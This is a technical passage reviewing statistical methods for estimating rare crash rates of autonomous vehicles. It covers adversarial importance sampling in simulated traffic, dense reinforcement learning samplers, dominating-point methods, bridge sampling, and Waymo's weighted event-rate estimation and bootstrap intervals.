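Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, changed the behaviour of one car at a time, and only at critical moments. They began by simulating ordinary motorway traffic. They used recordings of University of Michigan test cars to count how often drivers took each of 33 actions in each situation: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. They then sampled each simulated car's action from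 these frequencies once a second.

The altered version, which they call the *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*, adds a check at every step:

1. For each possible action of each nearby car, multiply its natural probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to a collision with the tested car. The result is the action's *criticality*.
2. Add up the criticalities of each car's actions. If at least one car's total is above a threshold, such as zero, the moment is critical, and the car with the highest total becomes the *principal other vehicle*.
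3. Draw that car's action from an altered distribution. All the other cars keep their natural probabilities.

The estimated collision chance has to come from somewhere, and the tester doesn't know how the target policy will react. Feng and colleagues used standard models of car-following and lane-changing as a stand-in for it. With c(s, u) as the stand-in's collision chance and C(s) as the car's total criticality, the altered distribution is

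q(u | s) = ε p(u | s) + (1 − ε) p(u | s) c(s, u) / C(s)

The second term is the ideal sampler with the stand-in's crash probabilities in place of the true ones. The first term protects against errors in the stand-in. It keeps every natural action possible, so the support condition holds even for crashes to which the stand-in assigns zero probability, and it caps each individual ratio at 1/ε. In the cut-in example with ε = 0.5, the car cuts in about half the time, and the ratio is 0.002 when it does and 2 when it doesn't.

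Altering only one car at a time is a reasonable simplification, because about 91.5% of deaths in US traffic crashes in 2018 occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles. It also keeps the product short. For one of the policies they tested, Feng and colleagues altered 6.5 of the about 380 actions nearby cars took per mile, or fewer than two on average in a 400-metre test.

The first of two simulated policies combined the standard driver models. The second was trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In simulated traffic, the first crashed about once every 513,000 miles and the second about once every 1.54 million. Human drivers on US highways average one crash every 479,000 miles. Each evaluation ran until the 90% confidence interval extended no more than 30% either side of the estimate, which takes about 30 crashes with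 naive Monte Carlo. Testing in the altered traffic reached this precision with about 500 times fewer tests for the first policy and 6,000 times fewer for the second.

Computing time for the first policy also fell, from 19 hours to just over three minutes on the same 500 processor cores. Learning the collision chances for car-following had taken about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

The exact size of the reduction in testing is less certain. The main reported figure for the second policy is 23,200 tests, but averages over ten repetitions range from 2,270 to 9,400, depending on ε. Part of this variation may come from stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough, which can happen before a heavily weighted crash has appeared. The higher crash rate again overstates the reduction, since the second policy crashed in 4.6% of altered tests, roughly 285,000 times its natural rate.

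### Dense reinforcement learning

An ε of 0.5 works over 400 metres, but it would fail over a long trip. At 6.5 alterations per mile, a 25-kilometre drive contains about 100 critical moments, and each one that passes without incident can double the weight. Over that distance, the tester has to intervene much less often and choose the moments carefully.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to make this choice. The network receives the positions and speeds of the cars and outputs a probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, that the principal other vehicle will make its most dangerous manoeuvre. The remaining probability is split among that car's other actions in the same proportions as in natural driving.

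One might expect the network to earn a reward for causing crashes. Instead, its reward comes from the variance of the estimate:

r = −y · w_new · w_fixed

Here y is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, w_new is the run's weight under the new sampler, which is being trained, and w_fixed is its weight under the separate, fixed sampler that generates the training runs. Averaged over those runs, r equals −E[w²y] for the new sampler, where E[w²y] is the part of the variance that depends on the choice of sampler. The reward r is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a run with one. The penalty for a crash is smaller if the new sampler makes that crash more likely, because w_new is then smaller.

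A fixed sampler generates the training runs, making the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments. It is used because a network that generated its own runs could avoid the penalty by never producing the most heavily penalised crashes. When Feng and colleagues let the network generate its own runs, the resulting sampler underestimated the crash rate, even though a rising crash count during training had suggested progress.

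The word "dense" in the title refers to how the training data are prepared. After each run, reinforcement learning makes the choices that preceded a good reward more likely and those that preceded a bad one less likely. At a step where no action can affect the crash probability, these adjustments average out to zero over many runs, but in any single run they add noise. Crashes are so rare that nearly all the data consist of such steps, and their noise hides the useful signal.

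Feng and colleagues delete the uncritical steps from the training data and join the critical steps on either side. They identify critical steps by an upper estimate of the crash probability over a short period, such as the next second. They prove that the deletion leaves the average adjustment to the network unchanged. Under an additional independence assumption, it also reduces the variance of the adjustment at least in proportion to the share of steps removed. In a trial where the only aim was to cause crashes, the deletion removed 99.3% of the steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

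The deletion affects only training. During a test, the simulator runs every step and records the ratio p/q at each critical step. If the test ends in a crash, the product of these ratios is the crash's weight. A badly trained network makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because every natural action remains possible. In this literature, "unbiased" means unbiased relative to the simulated natural traffic, not to a real road.

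Feng and colleagues checked this by running 234 million tests in natural traffic and 3.15 million in altered traffic. The raw crash rate was 1.58 per ten million tests in natural traffic and 3.21 per thousand in altered traffic. After weighting, the rates agreed, both overall and for different crash types and collision speeds. But the natural tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the check could have missed a 20% error in the overall rate and larger errors for individual crash types.

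The table gives the number of tests needed for the same 30% precision in both papers. It excludes the runs used for training.

| Experiment | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, driver-model policy, 400 m | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, learned policy, 400 m | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023, two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
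| 2023, three-lane motorway, 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| 2023, three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| 2023, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| 2023, real car on motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, real car on urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the three-lane motorway, lengthening each test from 400 metres to 25 kilometres reduced the speed-up by a little more than half. This is impressive, given that 80 small alterations were enough to ruin the estimate in the drifting example. The same sampler, without retraining, also gave a speed-up of about 1,000 for a second simulated policy.

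### A real car in simulated traffic

The last two experiments in the table used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Feng and colleagues tested it on a 4-kilometre motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. A traffic simulator supplied the other cars and sent their positions to the Lincoln by radio. The Lincoln braked and swerved in response to these simulated cars, and colliding with one did no damage.

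The numbers of natural tests correspond to about 1.2 crashes per million tests on the motorway and 1.4 on the urban track. The driving software received the other cars' positions directly instead of having to detect them, so these rates exclude crashes caused by perception failures and are not crash rates for Autoware as a whole.

The speed-up of more than 100,000 comes from a simpler traffic model than the one used in the simulations. The researchers made the substitution because the more realistic traffic would have required around 10,000 laps in the Lincoln, too many for a university group. The results show that the method can run on a physical car, but the speed-ups of about 1,000 to 2,000 are a better guide to how much it speeds up testing in realistic traffic.

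The same research group has since made the method part of a proposed safety test for outside examiners, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In its simulated traffic, drivers sometimes fail to notice a neighbouring car, and the frequency of these errors is adjusted to match real crash types. The tests again alter one car at critical moments and multiply the ratios. In the paper's text, the altered distribution is an average that includes the natural one, but the printed equation omits the natural distribution and needs correcting before use. As printed, it would prevent the altered car from making any manoeuvre that is harmless according to the stand-in, and the support condition could fail.

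*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to a newer version, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and at Mcity. It estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. This is far higher than the 2023 track result, but the software and the traffic model had both changed, so the difference doesn't show that Autoware got worse. The result also doesn't show how well the method handles rare crashes, because at one crash every 330 miles, naive Monte Carlo would reach 30% precision in about 10,000 simulated miles.

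### Accelerated Policy Evaluation

Feng and colleagues' samplers rely on a stand-in to identify dangerous actions. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead try to learn the crash probability v from the target policy's own runs. Their method, *Accelerated Policy Evaluation*, treats everything random in the environment as an adversary's choice, and the adversary's behaviour gradually approaches the zero-variance distribution.

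The method keeps a running estimate of v for each state and updates it after every step, without waiting for the run to end. If the step ended in a crash, the new evidence is 1, and otherwise it is the current estimate of v for the state just reached. In both cases the method multiplies it by that step's ratio p/q and moves the old estimate part of the way towards the result. It then resets the adversary's probability for the action just taken to

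p(u | s) · v(next state) / v(s)

with 1 in place of v(next state) after a crash, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. This is the ideal sampler with current estimates in place of the true values. A minimum probability keeps the ratios from growing without limit.

Xu and colleagues prove that both the estimates and the adversary converge to the correct values when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The proof does not cover their driving version, in which positions and speeds are continuous. That version therefore replaces the table of values with a statistical model that interpolates between states, and it represents the adversary with a normalizing flow.

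In the small driving experiment, a car turned left at a junction at constant speed while one other car approached. In the harder of two settings, the true crash probability was 1.70 in a million. The trained adversary caused a crash in 75% of runs, and the estimate settled after about 1,000 runs. Naive Monte Carlo would need 1.76 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

The estimates were poor, however. Over five repetitions they averaged about 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million. Their root-mean-square error was 3.07 in a million, almost twice the true rate. Always estimating zero would have given a smaller error, although zero would be a dangerous answer for a safety test. The experiment shows that the method can find the right order of magnitude quickly, but a single repetition could not establish whether one release is safer than another.

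A cross-entropy sampler in the same experiment caused crashes even more often than the adversary, but its estimate was practically zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on only some of the ways to crash.

Accelerated Policy Evaluation also computes its final estimate from the learned values, so it has the same weakness as surrogate methods. A tester could avoid this by freezing the adversary after training and weighting the results of new runs, as in the last step of the cross-entropy method, though the estimate might still vary widely.

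### Finding failures without estimating a rate

Many testers use an adversary simply to make the target policy fail, so that engineers can see how it fails. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two learned search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and finds failures where naive Monte Carlo finds none. It then looks for patterns in the failures and for the time steps that contributed most to them, so that engineers know where to start.

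Such a search shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. In the trial of dense reinforcement learning that aimed only to cause crashes, the network controlled the eight nearest cars and received 20 points for every crash, however unlikely the manoeuvres that caused it. In one crash, three cars acted together to box in the tested car. Such a crash might happen once in a billion miles or never, but it would earn the same 20 points as a common rear-end collision.

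*Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) makes the adversary behave more like a human driver by first training a model to imitate recorded drivers and then adjusting it to create danger. The resulting crashes are more believable and so more useful for debugging, but their frequency in the simulator still reflects the adversary rather than real traffic.

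Producing an estimate from such a search would require the natural and altered probabilities of every action, and a record of the runs that did not crash. The adversary would also have to keep trying less effective manoeuvres. An adversary that maximises crashes tends to settle on the manoeuvres that cause the most, which can violate the support condition for other kinds of crash.

Liu and colleagues use a separate test for each of the two purposes. Their competency test covers specific skills, such as responding to a cut-in. It leaves out cases that are trivially safe or physically impossible to survive, and samples the harder of the remaining cases more densely. The car passes only if it avoids a collision in every case. Autoware.Universe passed for six of 14 skills, which leaves its developers eight to work on. The crash rate came entirely from the second test, which uses natural probabilities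 and weights.

The same distinction applies to driving on public roads. A company that sends its cars to difficult junctions at busy times will probably see more problems per mile. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of validation methods, found no work that calculates how much choosing hard routes like this reduces the road miles needed. For that calculation, the company would have to know how much more often each dangerous situation arises on the hard routes than in ordinary driving, but nobody sets those probabilities on a real road.

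## When the sampler misses a way of failing

A sampler can satisfy the support condition and still miss a whole kind of crash, because the condition requires only that every crash have some chance of being sampled. If one kind turns up once in several thousand trillion draws, the estimate is still correct on average, but nobody will ever do enough runs to benefit from that.

### A second way to crash

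In the braking example, x measured how severely the car ahead brakes, and the policy crashed whenever x exceeded 4. Suppose the policy also crashes when x is below −4.2, because the car ahead suddenly accelerates and the policy follows it into a junction. Braking crashes have a probability of 3.17 in 100,000 and acceleration crashes 1.33 in 100,000, so the true crash rate is 4.50 in 100,000.

The tester samples as before, from a normal distribution with mean 4. A draw from it falls below −4.2 with probability 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If a billion testers did a million runs each, there would be about an 11% chance that any of them would see an acceleration crash. Practically every tester therefore gets an estimate near 3.17 in 100,000, which is 30% too low.

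The estimator remains unbiased because an acceleration crash would carry a weight of at least e^24.8, or about 59 billion. In a sample of 450 runs, one such crash would push the estimated crash probability above 100 million. Such absurd overestimates are too rare to see in practice, but in the average they offset the underestimates that people actually get.

A search can easily end up with this sampler. If it scores danger by the time-to-collision with the car ahead, mild acceleration looks like the safest behaviour in the batch, because the gap is growing. Only an acceleration crash would reveal the problem, and a first batch of 1,000 natural runs has a 1.3% chance of containing one. Even a cross-entropy search given examples of both kinds of crash could not cover them with a single normal distribution of fixed width. The best-fitting mean would be 1.66, between the two regions, and about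 two draws in a billion would land in the acceleration-crash region.

The sampler can also miss the more common kind of crash. If acceleration crashes began at −3.8, they would be more than twice as common as braking crashes, and the same sampler's estimate would be less than a third of the true rate.

### Why the usual checks look reassuring

With 450 runs, the tester calculates a relative standard error of about 10% and a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 3.8 in 100,000, which excludes the true rate. More runs make this worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong value. With 45,000 runs, it is 3.1 to 3.2 in 100,000. The true standard error of the 450-run estimate is about 91, which is absurdly large for a probability, but nearly all of it comes from draws that in practice never happen.

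Effective sample size doesn't reveal the missed acceleration crashes either. The 225 or so observed crashes have an effective sample size of about 82, which looks adequate. Calculated over all 450 runs, including those without a crash, it would be only a few, because a few mild scenarios have very large weights. But it would be just as low if acceleration crashes didn't exist and the estimate were excellent. *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021) explains that the usual effective sample size is a reasonable check on the sampling distribution but does not assess how well the sample estimates a particular quantity.

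A better diagnostic can't solve this problem. Suppose one policy crashes only above 4 and another also crashes below −4.2. If no draw falls below −4.2, both policies produce the same outcomes with the same weights, so anything calculated from those runs is the same for both. To tell the policies apart, the tester needs either runs from elsewhere or an assumption about where crashes can occur.

The problem is general. According to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), a tester who stops once the estimated variance is small enough will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however hard the estimation problem is. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) analyses the two-region case, with crash thresholds at γ and −kγ, k below 3, and samples drawn around γ. As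 γ grows, the true mean squared weight of the crashes, relative to the squared crash rate, grows exponentially, while the value that testers observe grows only in proportion to γ. In the braking example, where γ = 4 and k = 1.05, the true value is 1.8 × 10¹⁵ and the observed one is about 5.5.

### Dominating points

If the tester knows about both kinds of crash, they can draw half the scenarios around 4 and half around −4.2. This gives a relative standard error of 10% in about 550 runs, while naive Monte Carlo needs 2.2 million. These two points are the *dominating points* of the problem, meaning that each is the most likely crash in its part of the scenario space.

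With several parameters, the definition needs more care. Suppose the parameters are independent and standard normal, so that the origin is the most ordinary scenario. A set of crashes a₁, a₂ and so on is a dominating set if every crash x satisfies

a · (x − a) ≥ 0

for at least one a in the set, and if removing any point would break this rule. Geometrically, draw a plane through a at right angles to the line from the origin. The point a covers the crashes on the far side of the plane. If the tester samples around a, the weight of a scenario is

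w(x) = e^(|a|²/2 − a·x)

The weight on the far side never exceeds its value at a, e^(−|a|²/2), but on the near side it can become enormous, as it did for acceleration crashes when the tester sampled only around 4. A sampler that covers all the dominating points therefore keeps the weight of every crash from becoming enormous. Including unnecessary points does some harm, because it leaves fewer draws around each point.

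A convex crash region, meaning one without dents or gaps, has a single dominating point, but a region with several dents may have many, even if it is in one piece. With a learned driving policy, the tester has to discover the region's shape from simulations.

### Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, deal with this by estimating an upper bound on the crash rate instead of the rate itself. Their method deliberately counts every scenario as dangerous unless the data show that it is safe:

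1. Run a first batch of scenarios, found by any search method, and label each one as a crash or safe.
2. Train a neural network to separate the crashes from the safe runs.
3. Adjust the network's threshold until the observed safe runs vouch for every scenario that it classifies as safe. The rest form an *outer approximation*, a set that contains all the crashes and probably some safe scenarios too.
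4. Find the most likely scenario in this set, remove everything that it covers, and repeat until nothing is left. This gives the set's dominating points.
5. Sample around all of them and calculate the weighted share of draws that fall in the set.

Step 3 assumes *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if a scenario ends in a crash, so does every scenario that is at least as extreme in every parameter. Under this assumption, a safe run implies that all the milder scenarios between it and the origin are also safe. Step 4 is feasible because this type of network has a boundary made of flat pieces, which standard optimisation software can search exactly. Step 5 needs no simulator because the network determines whether each draw counts.

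In the braking example, a tester would apply this separately to braking and acceleration. Suppose the strongest acceleration among the safe runs is x = −3.2. All values below −3.2 then count as dangerous, so even if the tester knows the braking threshold exactly, the upper bound is 72 in 100,000, or 16 times the true rate. One more safe run, at −4.1, would lower it to 5.2 in 100,000. But a tester who assumed that only braking could be dangerous would get 3.17 in 100,000 again. The basic version of the algorithm makes this kind of assumption, that all crashes lie in one known direction from the origin.

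The guarantee is that the estimate has at most a chosen small probability of falling more than a chosen fraction below the true rate. The number of runs needed grows slowly, as a power of log(1/μ). The guarantee requires a monotone crash region, a known normal distribution of scenarios, and an outer approximation with dominating points that satisfy some technical conditions. The later version by Arief and colleagues extends it to other thin-tailed distributions. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can lie above the true rate.

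In a two-parameter test with two dominating points, a cross-entropy sampler with a single normal distribution found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, but its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy sampler with two normal distributions did well. The new method's bounds also did well, even though the method's first batch came from the faulty single-normal sampler.

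Arief and colleagues also simulated a car following a human driver whose acceleration changed at random every four seconds for a minute, which gave 15 parameters. The boundary taken directly from the safe runs' coverage, without a network, was jagged and had 5,644 dominating points, compared with 42 for the network's smoother boundary. The method calculated its bound with a relative error of around 1% in 1,000 runs, which took about 400 seconds, compared with an estimated 3.7 months for naive Monte Carlo. The 1% describes the bound's precision. Naive sampling produced no crashes, so nobody knows how close the bound is to the crash rate.

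Monotonicity was plausible there because the following car used a simple formula and harder braking by the car ahead is worse for it. Plots of pairs of parameters supported the assumption. A learned policy may violate it, and the upper bound could then be too low.

### Deep importance sampling and traffic signs

An upper bound several times too high is of little use for comparing two good releases. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) therefore drops the outer approximation. Its *deep importance sampling* still trains a network and samples around the network's dominating points, but it checks whether each sampled scenario actually fails and weights the ones that do. This removes the deliberate overestimate, but it also removes the guarantee.

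The table compares the two approaches in a driving test, where one car cuts in while another follows closely behind, and in a traffic-sign recognition test with random noise added to the images. For the refined upper bound, the search collects its first-stage runs in several batches, each near the current boundary.

| Method | Driving: speed-up | Driving: result ÷ true rate | Signs: speed-up | Signs: result ÷ true rate |
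|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep importance sampling | 2.4 | 1.01 | 43 | 1.02 |
| Upper bound | 13 | 5.3 | 154 | 14 |
| Upper bound, refined | 11 | 2.5 | 91 | 9.5 |

The upper bounds look faster partly because the target is a relative error, which allows a larger absolute error when the result is larger.

With less noise, sign-recognition errors became rarer, and the speed-up of deep importance sampling rose to 659. This figure may be too high. The optimisation software's search stopped after 72 hours with 100 dominating points, although the images had far more, so the sampler could have missed many errors. The naive sample size used for comparison was calculated from the error rate, not measured in actual runs. If that rate came from the sampler itself, any missed errors would lower it, which would increase the calculated naive sample size and overstate the speed-up.

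The agreement to within 2% is also weak evidence. The naive sample size given for the 43-fold result implies an error rate of about 5.5 in a million. According to the paper, the reference values come from a million naive samples, which would contain only five or six errors at that rate, too few to confirm agreement to within 2%.

### Approaching failure through intermediate levels

Multilevel splitting, which Norden and colleagues used on OpenPilot, replaces the safest runs at each level with slightly varied copies of the more dangerous ones. It can search for several kinds of crash at once, provided the danger score rises on the way to each.

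In the braking example, a score based on the distance to the car ahead would fail because the first level would discard every run in which that car accelerated. Small changes to the surviving runs could not recover those runs, because the intermediate runs would involve ordinary driving, which now scores below the required level. The estimate would again be about 3.17 in 100,000. Even with a good score, the small changes have to spread the copies throughout the remaining region, or the final sample will consist of near-duplicates of a few early runs.

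Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, make the levels gradual. If d(x) measures how far scenario x is from failing, and is zero for a failure, then level k samples in proportion to

ρₖ(x) = p(x) e^(−βₖ d(x))

With β at zero, this is natural driving. Raising β makes safe scenarios steadily rarer, but never forbids them as splitting does. Because d changes smoothly, the method can use its slope to move scenarios towards failure. To measure how much total probability is lost between one level and the next, it uses scenarios from both:

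Zₖ / Zₖ₋₁ = E_{k−1}[√(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁)] / E_k[√(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ)]

Here Zₖ is the total of ρₖ over all scenarios. This *bridge* is accurate when neighbouring levels overlap, and a normalizing flow reshapes the levels so that they overlap more.

The method used 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls per estimate, and the methods it was compared with used the same number. The table gives the typical relative error over ten repetitions, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error. The two racing policies steer a simulated car from images, and failure means an extremely low score.

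| Test | Failures per million | Naive Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate failure regions | 3.6 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Toy car climbing a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, 100 wind parameters | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did well with two separate failure regions because the score led to both equally. It did worse than naive Monte Carlo on the hill, where the failure region was thin and twisted. Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error in every test. For the racing policies, however, the error figures include only the variation between repetitions, because Sinha and colleagues considered their reference rates too uncertain. These figures would therefore not reveal a kind of failure that every repetition missed.

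The method's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that the moves have spread the scenarios thoroughly through each level, which hasn't happened when a region is missing. The method also needs the slope of the danger score, which many simulators don't provide. For the racing tests, Sinha and colleagues had to fit a separate statistical model to supply it.

### Keeping some natural driving in the sample

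A *defensive mixture* draws a share α of scenarios from the accelerated sampler and the rest from the natural distribution. Feng and colleagues used the same idea when they kept a share of each car's natural behaviour in the altered traffic. No weight can then exceed

W = 1/(1 − α)

With half of the draws natural, the largest possible weight is 2, instead of billions.

This doesn't make the missing crashes appear quickly. In 900 runs of the braking example, 450 would be natural, with a 0.6% chance of including an acceleration crash. In the other 99.4% of such sets of 900 runs, the estimate would still be near 3.17 in 100,000. Reaching a true relative standard error of 10% would take 1.3 million runs, not much better than the 2.2 million for naive Monte Carlo, because only the natural draws provide information about crashes that the accelerated sampler misses.

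The cap on the weights does make it possible to calculate an upper bound that holds whatever the sampler has missed. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one that adds two margins to the weighted estimate. The first depends on the observed variance. The second doesn't depend on the outcomes at all:

7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

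where N is the number of runs and 1 − β the confidence level. With 95% confidence and W = 2, this is about 17/N. After 900 runs, the upper bound therefore cannot be below 1,900 in 100,000, and it would take about 380,000 runs to bring this margin alone down to the true crash rate. Naive Monte Carlo without a crash gives the much lower bound of 3/n.

The weighted bound becomes competitive when there is enough data for naive sampling to find many failures. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated drone that left its permitted height range in about 1.37% of runs. Their model of the failure region had missed some of the failures, so they drew only 15% of scenarios from it. After a million runs, the weighted upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for naive Monte Carlo. This shows that the bound can tolerate a faulty sampler, but a failure rate of one in 73 is far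 higher than the crash rate of a good driving policy.

### Failures the simulator cannot produce

None of these methods protects against failures outside the simulated parameter space. The braking example describes every scenario by the behaviour of the car ahead. No value of x represents a mattress falling from a lorry, so no sampler, network or danger level can lead to it. The natural half of a defensive mixture doesn't help, because it comes from the same model, and the upper bounds apply only to crashes within that model. Sinha and colleagues say that they take the model of the operating environment as given, so all failures lie within it by definition.

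Their toy car shows that even a small change in conditions can fall outside the model. Other researchers had correctly proved that its controller would reach the required score from every starting position in a certain range, but their proof assumed that the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed about 16 times in a million.

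## Turning sampled simulations into a rate with an interval

Waymo can simulate its own driving logs again with new software in control, so it doesn't have to invent scenarios. But it has far more logged driving than it can simulate, and the simulations produce far more suspicious events than people can check, so it has to sample both the logs and the events. Chen and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, describe how to calculate an event rate from these samples and how to put an interval around it when only a few events are found.

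### Sampling the logs and then the events

Waymo cuts its logs into *run segments*, short continuous blocks of driving, and processes them in three steps:

1. Choose segments to simulate. A machine-learning model predicts how likely each segment is to produce a suspicious event. Segments with higher predictions, such as those on busy roads with other road users close by, have a higher probability of selection.
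2. Simulate the chosen segments with the new software. A program automatically flags *candidate events*.
3. Choose candidates for human review, again with probabilities from a machine-learning model. Reviewers decide whether each candidate really is an event of the kind being counted.

Human review is slow, but many definitions need judgement. The paper's main example is traffic congestion caused by the robotaxi, where a reviewer has to decide whether the road would have been jammed anyway.

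Each choice is an independent random draw, like tossing a biased coin. If a segment has probability s of being simulated and its candidate has probability h of being reviewed, the overall probability is p = s × h. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which two statisticians published in 1952, counts each confirmed event as 1/p events:

θ̂ = (1/m) Σ 1/pᵢ

The sum runs over the confirmed events, and m is the mileage in the original logs, in millions. Suppose a segment had a 10% chance of simulation and its candidate a 5% chance of review. Then p is 0.005, and if reviewers confirm the event, it counts as 200 events. With 10 million logged miles, the event adds 20 per million miles to the estimate.

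As with importance weights, the sampling probabilities cancel on average, so the estimator is unbiased. On average, it equals the rate Waymo would have found by simulating every logged segment and having reviewers check every candidate. Unbiasedness doesn't establish that the simulated traffic reacts realistically or that old logs resemble future driving.

Even this limited claim depends on the program in step 2 flagging every true event. Any event it misses has no chance of review, which violates the support condition and makes the estimate too low. Chen and colleagues mention giving segments without a candidate some chance of review as well. That chance would have to be small to keep the amount of review manageable, so any event found this way would have a very large weight.

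### Estimating before the review is finished

Developers want a rate estimate before reviewers have checked all the sampled candidates. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (Terres, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo produces one. Its reviewers work in tiers. The first tier rejects clear false alarms and passes the rest to more experienced reviewers, and the last makes the final decision.

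Suppose the program flags 1,000 candidates. The first tier has checked 200 of them and passed on 50. The second tier has checked 40 of those 50 and passed on 10, and the third has checked all 10 and confirmed 4. The estimated number of true events among the 1,000 candidates is

4 × (10/10) × (50/40) × (1,000/200) = 25

Terres and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased at every stage of the review, as long as each tier picks its candidates at random. Reviewers can check a larger share of the candidates in more promising groups, and the same calculation applies within each group. The proof also assumes that the program misses no true events and that the final human verdicts are always right.

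### Why a bootstrap interval can be too narrow

Both the number of confirmed events and their weights vary by chance. Chen and colleagues model this variation with a *compound Poisson* model. The number of confirmed events follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, and each event's weight is drawn independently from an unknown distribution. Segments must be separate enough that their events are independent, and each segment can contain at most one event.

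Under this model, the variance of the weighted total is the expected number of confirmed events multiplied by their average squared weight. The sum of the observed squared weights, Σw², estimates this variance. If Waymo simulated and reviewed everything, every weight would be 1, and a total of four events would have an estimated variance of four. Some uncertainty would remain because another set of logged miles could easily have contained two events or seven.

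With many events, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors is a good 90% interval. But Terres and colleagues write that the event types that matter most in practice usually have fewer than five to ten events, and with so few, the lower end of the interval can be negative.

A common alternative is the *Poisson bootstrap*, which *Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications* (Bohm and Zech, 2013) used for weighted events in physics. It imitates repeating the whole study many times, for example 10,000. Each repetition draws a random count for every observed event from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, multiplies each count by the event's weight and adds up the products. The interval spans the middle 90% of the totals.

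The bootstrap can only reuse events that reviewers have already confirmed. If they have confirmed none, every repetition gives a total of zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. When samples contain 0.1 true events on average, about 90% of them contain none, so what is intended to be a 90% interval includes the true rate at most 10% of the time. With a single event of weight 1, the bootstrap interval is 0 to 3, while the exact 90% interval for a Poisson count of one is 0.05 to 4.7.

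Terres and colleagues measured this problem in simulated reviews with a closely related bootstrap. When events were rare and the review rate was low, 90% intervals included the true rate only about 60% of the time. They recommended the *Gamma method*, an older technique from medical statistics that replaces the distribution of the weighted total with a Gamma distribution of the same mean and variance. Its intervals included the true rate about 97% of the time but were up to three times as wide.

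### The exponential bootstrap

Chen and colleagues' new method, the *exponential bootstrap*, multiplies each weight by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Such a number can be close to zero but is always positive. For a 90% interval, the bounds are

lower bound = 5th percentile of Σ wᵢeᵢ

upper bound = 95th percentile of (Σ wᵢeᵢ + w\*e\*)

where the eᵢ and e\* are the random numbers and w\* is the *next weight*, the weight assumed for one further event that the sample happened not to include.

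The extra event is easiest to explain when all the weights are 1. If events are scattered at random along a line, one per metre on average, the number in the first λ metres has a Poisson distribution with mean λ. A stretch of unknown length λ that contains three events must end between the third event and the fourth. The third event's position is the sum of three exponentially distributed gaps, which gives the lower bound for λ, and the fourth's is the sum of four, which gives the upper bound. This produces the standard exact interval for three events, 0.8 to 7.8.

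With no events, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 3.0 times the next weight, w\*. This is the 3/n rule with w\* in place of 1/n.

For unequal weights, Chen and colleagues extend the reasoning with Ronald Fisher's *fiducial argument*, which treats the observed counts as fixed and the unknown rates as random. The argument doesn't prove that the interval includes the true rate as often as it should, so they check that by simulation.

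We must also choose a value for the next weight. The cautious choice is the largest possible weight, but this is often too large to be useful. If the least promising segments had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a reviewer, their weight would be 10,000, and a sample with no events would give an upper bound of 30,000. Chen and colleagues instead use the largest observed weight or the estimated root-mean-square weight of confirmed events, whichever is greater.

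Estimating the root-mean-square weight requires an assumption about how well the sampling works. Let r be the probability that a segment leads to a true event. Chen and colleagues assume that the sampling probability follows

p ∝ r^γ

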